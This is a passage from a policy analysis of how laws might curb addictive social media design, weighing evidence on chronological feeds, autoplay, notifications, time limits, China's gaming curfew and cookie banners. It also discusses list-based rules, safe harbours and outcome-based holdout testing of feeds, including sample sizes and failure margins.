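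Lobbying is another worry, because a few words in a definition can be worth a great deal to a company and hardly anyone else will read them. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report for the think tank CERRE, recommend rules that vary with the feature, the user and the context. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. The three wrote in a personal capacity, and the companies bear no responsibility for the contents. The companies' interests also conflict. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger recommend, for example, that phones offer system-wide controls on activity and notifications, which apps could rely on for their own compliance. That would suit TikTok better than Apple, which would have to build the controls.

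Under a general standard, companies can still lobby later, when officials write guidelines or negotiate a settlement. Outsiders see less of the lobbying at that stage, whereas anyone can read an exemption written into a statute.

### Showing the newest posts first

Researchers have tested one rule, showing the newest posts first, much more thoroughly than the others. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months and left others with the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over what they published.

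People who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average monthly user in the US, while people with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, according to Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The second group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the first. What they saw changed as well:

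| | Average share of the feed | Change with newest posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts, Facebook | 13.5% | Up 15.2% |
| Political posts, Instagram | 5.3% | Up 4.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | Up 68.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | Up 22.1% |
| Uncivil posts, Facebook | 3.2% | Down 43% |
| Uncivil posts, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

A law requiring this newest-first feed would have reduced time spent and rudeness on Facebook, but it would also have shown people more from unreliable sources. Presumably the ranking had been demoting some of those sources, which a strict newest-first rule would not do. The increase may matter less than it seems, because *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that, in another experiment from the same election, cutting people's exposure to such sources by about 70% had no measurable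 effect on numerous outcomes. The newest-first feed had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge either.

In the companies' own tests, people used newest-first feeds less. *Bonsai* (2025) cites a group of users whom Twitter kept on such a feed for years, and who saw about 38% fewer posts a day in November 2021. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The effect may vary over time, though. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months.

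All these tests changed the feed for some users while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment can't show how a ranking changes what people post. If a law put everyone on a newest-first feed, creators would have more reason to post often.

The effect of switching feeds may also depend on which feed people used first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among those who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological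 one had no significant effect on political opinions, and the drop in engagement, 0.06 standard deviations, could have been chance. Neither switch affected well-being.

Part of the explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the feed was gone. A ban on ranking might therefore do more for a child who has never used a ranked feed than for one who has used one for three years. That is a guess, since the participants were adults and the lasting effects were on politics, not sleep or self-control.

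In interviews for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), users of Mastodon, a social network without a central owner, generally preferred its newest-first order, and one called it "not manipulated". But some missed having the most relevant posts at the top. A law that required newest-first order everywhere would take away their choice of how posts are ordered.

### Autoplay, notifications and time limits

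There is less evidence about single features. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* studied 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half switched autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers then compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Switching autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter.

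People without autoplay also left about 24 seconds more between episodes. This fits the idea that autoplay removes a moment when people would otherwise decide whether to keep watching, but it doesn't show that they were better off for stopping. Participants, who didn't yet know the results, disagreed about whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its effects. Before the experiment, they had generally felt in control of their viewing. The sample was also small and excluded anyone who had previously switched autoplay off, who would be the most likely to want a ban.

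Research on notifications suggests that the details of a rule matter. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none at all had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. On these results, a rule that batched notifications would work better than one that blocked them all, even though blocking removes more of them. The study didn't test blocking notifications only at night, when most people would expect to miss less.

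The effect of a time limit depends a lot on how easily the user can lift it. In a 2018 experiment with 143 University of Pennsylvania students, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked one group to use Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for no more than ten minutes each a day. After three weeks, that group was less lonely and less depressed than the control group. These students had agreed to the limit and sent the researchers screenshots of their phone use, and most teenagers will not accept that much supervision from an app.

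TikTok limits teenagers to 60 minutes a day by default, but they can enter a passcode and carry on. The limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported in 2024. A law that required a default limit of one hour might achieve as little if it let teenagers bypass it the same way. Use fell by 16% in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where most people couldn't lift a limit until the next day.

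### China's gaming curfew

China has tested a time limit that users aren't supposed to be able to lift. Under a rule from November 2019, companies could let under-18s play online games for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. China replaced it with a stricter rule in 2021.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined seven billion hours of play from the eleven weeks before and eleven weeks after China's 2019 rule. The records covered more than a million games and came from Unity, whose software many game developers use. They counted play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. The share of accounts playing heavily rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Belgium and Sweden, which had no such rule, saw larger increases, so the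 rule probably didn't cause the rise. Heavy play didn't fall after the 2021 rule either.

The main weakness is that the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors had the same share of playtime on the Unity games and all cut their play in half, total playtime would have fallen by about 3%. But average weekly play per account rose by 7%, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours, which could have hidden a drop of that size. Zendle and his co-authors accept that adults may have played more while minors played less, but think it more likely that the policy was ineffective.

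Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, reached the opposite conclusion from a survey of 459 adolescents in rural China. Those who scored as addicted to their phones reported playing 3.5 hours a week in September 2021 and 2.6 hours a year later. The others reported 2.7 hours, then 2.4. Yang and colleagues credit the policy, but they had no comparison group, and their first survey began in the month the stricter rule took effect. The adolescents may also have been reluctant to admit playing longer than the law allowed. And people selected for high scores on a questionnaire tend to score lower the next time, even without a policy change.

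Both studies could be partly right. The Unity records come mainly from small developers, who may have lacked the means to check players' ages. Minors may have played less on Tencent's games, where the company checked ages, and more on other developers' games. Yang and colleagues also describe children who registered with a parent's identity card, got a relative to pass the face scan, or bought someone else's account. They cite a report that minors tend to turn to short videos once they can't play games, so parents who worry about screen time might not see much improvement.

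From 2011, a similar law in South Korea, the "Cinderella law," barred under-16s from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The country abolished it in 2021 because it was, in the words of Yang and colleagues, outdated and basically ineffective.

These gaming rules were about as precise as a law can be, so vagueness can't explain their poor results. They depended on knowing who was using the phone, and they covered one kind of entertainment but not others. Rules that switch off a feature for everybody don't need to identify the user, but they still leave people free to switch to other entertainment, as when someone who finds Netflix less absorbing without autoplay opens TikTok instead.

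### What happened to cookie banners

Cookie banners are the best-known test of rules that give users a control. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 11.8% of 680 popular UK sites using the five leading consent tools met even minimal legal requirements. Many made refusing harder than accepting. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

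The law was fairly clear that people must be able to refuse, but it left the design of the banner to companies that wanted them to accept. An off switch for autoplay has the same weakness. Netflix added one in 2020, but at the time of the autoplay experiment it was only in the browser version of the site, and 92% of the participants usually watched on a smart TV. Legislators could add more detail to the law, such as a requirement that the switch be on the same screen and device as autoplay. Each detail is easy to check, but the law gets longer and gives companies more specific limits to work around.

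Another response is to move the choice away from the company that profits from it. EFF wants browsers and phones to send an automatic signal refusing tracking, and wants the law to treat a banner that overrides the signal as unfair. California already requires businesses to honour such a signal, and the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to do so. Busch and colleagues propose similar system-level controls for time, spending and notifications. They would leave controls for features such as autoplay to each service, although a phone could in principle send a "no autoplay" signal too. The user would choose once, and every app would have to comply. This would give Apple and Google, which run video services of their own, more power over other companies' products.

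### A list with a general clause behind it

Legislators can use both a list and a standard, as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does by backing its blacklist with a general clause. A regulator can start with the list, which is easy to apply, and make the harder arguments under the general clause only for practices the list leaves out.

In the invented example, the ban with exceptions left 120 harmful services alone and restricted 50 harmless ones. Suppose a regulator uses complaints to choose 60 of the services outside the ban, 50 of them harmful, and acts against them under a general clause. If courts are wrong 20% of the time, they stop 40 of the harmful services and wrongly restrict two harmless ones. Total mistakes fall from 170 to 132 at a cost of €12 million, or about €320,000 for each mistake avoided, less than a tenth of what it cost to judge every service. Most of the saving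 comes from using complaints to choose the cases, so a regulator that chose 60 services at random, or by owner, would do much worse.

Albert and his co-authors want a stronger version of this combination. They would expand the blacklist, widen the general clause to cover the exploitation of "digital asymmetry" (the company's advantage in power and information), and reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to explain itself and hand over the relevant evidence when there were signs of an unfair practice. Reversing the burden makes sense for large platforms, because they have data that regulators lack. But a small company with a harmless feature may have no research and could lose for lack of evidence, so the duty could be confined to services above a certain size.

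The general clause also brings back some of the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove.

### Safe harbours and lists that change

A safe harbour deals with this by protecting a company that follows published requirements. Busch and colleagues suggest one for overlapping laws. Where the Digital Fairness Act extends existing rules to more companies, a company that already meets its own sector's rules would count as complying.

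American law has had a safe harbour for children's privacy since the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Industry groups can write their own guidelines, and if the Federal Trade Commission approves them, a company that follows them counts as complying with the Commission's rules. Supervision is the weak point, because the groups check the same companies they rely on for members. In 2021, the Commission removed a group from its approved list for the first time, after Commission staff raised concerns that the group might not be monitoring its members properly.

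For feeds, it is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. If switching autoplay off by default protected a company from every claim about addictive design, the company could switch it off and make its ranking more aggressive. If the protection covered only claims about autoplay, the company's lawyers would still worry about other claims. Legislators could instead protect a company that follows the published list from fines but not from orders to change. A regulator that found a new problem could then make the company fix it without fining the company for failing to predict the regulator's view. The company would also have less reason to look for problems itself, so the protection should probably not cover harm its own research had already found.

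Someone has to keep the list current, and drug law shows how an agency can do this. American chemists who sell synthetic drugs can alter a banned molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the list. The Drug Enforcement Administration can add the new substance temporarily, for up to two years with a possible extra year, while it gathers evidence for a permanent ban. A 1986 law also has a general clause for drugs the agency hasn't listed yet, which covers substances "substantially similar" to the most strictly controlled ones. General clauses are often vague, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found this one too vague to apply to one drug because chemists couldn't agree on whether the drug was similar to a controlled one.

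Temporary listing would suit app features well. A regulator that saw companies replacing autoplay with pulsing buttons could restrict the buttons for two years and require large platforms to test during that time whether the restriction changed how long people stayed. If it made no difference, the entry would lapse. Permanent lists have no such mechanism, and few people campaign to shorten them. An entry for an obsolete feature does little harm, but a mistaken ban on a useful one would stay in force until a legislature repealed it.

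## Could the law require measured outcomes instead?

Lawmakers could leave autoplay, streaks and ranking to the company and require evidence that the resulting feed serves its users, just as a car maker can design an engine however it likes as long as the exhaust passes a test. Replacing autoplay with a pulsing button would gain the company nothing, because regulators would judge only the feed's effect on people. But a feed has nothing as obvious to test as exhaust, so somebody would first have to decide what to measure.

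### What "Better Feeds" proposes

The most developed proposal is *Better Feeds*, in which Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to serve "long-term user value". They mean outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", or roughly what people would endorse on reflection. Each platform could choose its own method, such as letting people state what they want, or surveying some users and predicting everyone else's answers.

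A platform would first have to publish the inputs to its ranking and the weight on each, with the weights sorted into four groups by importance. Raw weights can mislead, because a company that measures watch time in seconds instead of minutes can cut the weight on it to a sixtieth without changing anyone's feed. Moehring and colleagues would therefore adjust each weight for how much the input varies. The platform would also publish the targets it uses to judge the teams that build the feed. An auditor should check those targets, because a company could keep one list for its staff and another for the public.

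Minors would get a feed optimised for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know what they value. The platform would also keep a "holdout group" of users on an older version of the feed for at least twelve months, publish how that group compares with everyone else, and pay for an independent audit of the test.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) puts these ideas into statutory language and extends the default to adults. Minnesota legislators have introduced versions in both chambers, according to the institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. A similar Illinois bill went to a Senate committee in February 2026. An Alabama bill covers transparency and user choice but, as the institute points out, omits the defaults and the holdout tests.

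### Running the test

Suppose a video app plans a year of changes. On 1 January it freezes the feed design for some users, while everyone else gets each update. It picks those users at random because people who would choose a frozen feed probably differ from those who wouldn't. Before the test starts, the company writes down the outcome it will measure, such as how often people say they stay on longer than they meant to, and how much worse the answers must get to count as a failure. In December it compares the two groups.

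The company still has to maintain the old feed. If it stops retraining the models behind it, the holdout group gets stale recommendations and the new feed looks good by comparison. Moehring and colleagues would let the company make urgent safety changes to both groups' feeds, such as changes meant to reduce suicidal thoughts.

Platforms usually test changes for days or weeks, which may be too short. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a recommender seems to have learned from a digital well-being measure and eventually reversed the measure's intended effect.

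The test also needs enough people to detect small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. The study assigned 9,386 people either to keep their usual ranking or to get one of five alternatives. The alternatives reduced hostility towards the other party's supporters by about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone at the median by about one percentile point.

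For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people needed is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes only about 1,570. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people partly because they surveyed the same people before and after, which removes some of the variation between individuals.

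People also stop answering surveys. Stray and colleagues got 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, 22% as many. If a company lost respondents at that rate, it would have to start with about 78,000 people per group, which an app with a hundred million users could easily do.

### A bad feed that stays the same

A holdout test of this kind compares people using this year's feed with people kept on last year's. If the feed kept teenagers awake in January and still does in December, both groups sleep equally badly and the company passes. The test can show that a feed is getting worse, but not that it was already bad.

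A law could require a different comparison, in which the second group might get a newest-first feed or the version without profiling that very large platforms in the EU already have to offer. The second group might instead get the same feed with autoplay off, which would provide the missing evidence on that feature's effect. To measure the effect of streaks as well, a regulator would need another group.

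### Deciding when a feed has failed

The model bill requires a company to run the test and publish the figures, but it sets no threshold for failure. Bad figures aren't in themselves a violation, though they might be evidence that the company hadn't built its default feed to maximise value. Moehring and colleagues expect publicity to be the main pressure on companies to improve, since they will want to show that a year of changes left people more satisfied.

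A stricter law could fail any feed that causes a statistically significant loss. This sounds reasonable, but it rewards companies for running small tests that can't detect much. The law could instead make the company rule out a loss larger than some margin, as drug regulators do when a new medicine has to be no worse than an old one. Here are two invented tests that both find a loss of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05:

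| | 2,200 people per group | 80,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.08 to +0.04 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Law forbids a significant loss | Pass | Fail |
| Law requires ruling out a loss above 0.05 | Fail | Pass |

The first law punishes a company that tests carefully and finds a tiny loss. The second seems better because it gives companies a reason to run large tests. Somebody still has to pick the 0.05, because statistics can't determine how much dissatisfaction is acceptable.

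### Choosing what to measure

Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. Hostility between the parties fell, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X. A regulator worried about polarisation would approve of the new feeds, but one worried about users' experiences might not. If the company could choose its outcome measure after seeing the results, it would presumably pick whichever had improved.

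The model bill lets each platform choose its own measures of value and requires only one. Watch time and clicks don't qualify, because the measure has to come from what users tell the platform or from predictions of their survey answers. But a company could still pick a flattering question, such as whether videos were entertaining.

*Better Feeds* also calls for companies to report how many people keep using the service. That figure is useful but would be a poor test on its own. Jonathan Stray told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, which is why companies do it.

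Two measures of the same harm can look very different. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, note that Facebook once put content that broke its bullying rules at 0.08% of all views, while surveys found that 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been bullied in the past week. Both figures could be right, because a teenager who sees 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and 0.08% of those is about one post. A platform will prefer to report the share of views.

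The First Amendment may also limit which outcomes American law can require platforms to report. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably violated the amendment by making platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. Moehring and colleagues therefore ask American legislators to require platforms to disclose how they measure value, and suggest that other countries also require figures on harm.

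### Optimising for the survey

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran. A feed could do something similar without anyone planning it. Meta already trains its Reels ranking on survey answers. If the law graded Reels on the same survey, the system would learn what makes people give high ratings, which might be showing them a funny video just before the question appears.

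Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, describe a similar problem with automated scores for harmful posts. A platform could improve its score by showing the same post with a different caption that the detector rates as safer. They propose giving every version of a post the score of the worst one. Changing the caption would then no longer improve the platform's score, but this fix wouldn't help with a survey about sleep.

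It would help if someone other than the company asked the questions. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online without needing data from the platforms. Lubin and colleagues propose that a court appoint researchers to put the company's own questions to its users and its rivals' users, so that a large gap between the two sets of answers would stand out. But an outside survey can't show what the feed caused unless the company tells the researchers who was in the holdout group.

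### Gains on average, harm to a few

Suppose a new feed makes 95% of users slightly happier, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the other 5% much unhappier, by 0.5. The average still rises:

(0.95 × 0.05) − (0.05 × 0.5) = +0.0225

The company would pass and could advertise the result. Both *Better Feeds* and the plan by Lubin and colleagues therefore call for separate results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1%. A company would have to recruit extra people from that group, because a purely random holdout would need about 1.7 million users to include 17,400 of them.

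Checking more groups produces more false alarms. With twenty independent groups and a 5% risk in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear harmed by luck. The groups therefore have to be chosen in advance, which works for heavy users and teenagers. It works less well for the girl with the diet videos, because the platform may never have identified the users who, like her, worry about their bodies. Asking users directly might find her. In an Instagram survey cited by Lubin and colleagues, 21% reported seeing something in the past week that made them feel worse about themselves.

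### What risk reports and audits have shown

The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit. On addictive design, the published reports cover procedures more than results. Isola found that Meta's 2025 reports for Facebook and Instagram have no separate section on well-being, which Meta explains by saying it is relevant to every risk, and no dedicated analysis of features that prolong use. TikTok's 2025 report renamed its online well-being category and added specialist teams, but otherwise largely kept the previous year's measures.

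One of those measures, the 60-minute default for minors, barely reduced teenagers' use. An outcome rule would have required TikTok to publish the size of the effect alongside the description of the tool.

The audits mostly check whether the controls exist and work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes YouTube's auditors at EY, who changed the recommender settings and found that this affected the output. TikTok's auditors at KPMG couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether its settings had worked throughout the audit period. The audit reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the services are quite different. Even basic disclosures can be missing. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that Facebook's page on how it recommends notifications appeared blank before an update in March 2025.

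Better auditors would help, but they can't verify an outcome that nobody has defined. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask for the results of an autoplay test TikTok had already run, but they couldn't make TikTok run one. The Commission, which has more leverage, could seek a holdout test in a settlement without waiting for a new law, because Article 35 lists testing recommender systems among the measures a platform may take against risks.

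A duty to test would also stop companies from avoiding research because they fear lawsuits. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. But a company can avoid disclosure by not running experiments. A required holdout test would remove that option.

### Small services

Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes two groups of 17,400 respondents, so a recipe app with 20,000 users couldn't do it even if everyone answered. At the response rate Stray and colleagues got, a service would need about 157,000 users.

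The model bill nevertheless sets no minimum size for platforms. It covers any online platform that does business in the state and ranks items using personal data, and it lets each user claim at least $5,000 per violation. If the recipe app had 3,000 users in Minnesota and skipped the test, it could owe them $15 million. Legislators could set a minimum size based on the smallest effect they want to detect, and leave smaller services to the regulator's own surveys.

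### Discretion moves into the metric

Under an outcome rule, an official doesn't have to decide whether a particular feed manipulated anyone. But someone has to choose the outcome, the comparison, the groups and the margin, and those choices can favour one company over another. For example, a rule would probably affect apps that people use in bed most if it measured lost sleep, and apps with a lot of political content most if it measured anger. The model bill leaves the value measures to the companies, but it lets the attorney general write the rules for holdout groups and exempt some safety changes from testing.

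The New Mexico judge objected to an independent monitor because it would have had this kind of discretion. The plan by Lubin and colleagues, two of whom gave evidence for the State in that case, has the same weakness if the researchers choose the measures after the court rules against a company.

A legislature could avoid most of this by writing the outcome and the margin into the statute and applying them to every large service. The political argument would then happen before anyone knew which companies would fail. An official could still decide whom to sue first, but if he chose a company with better published results than its rival, he would have to explain why.
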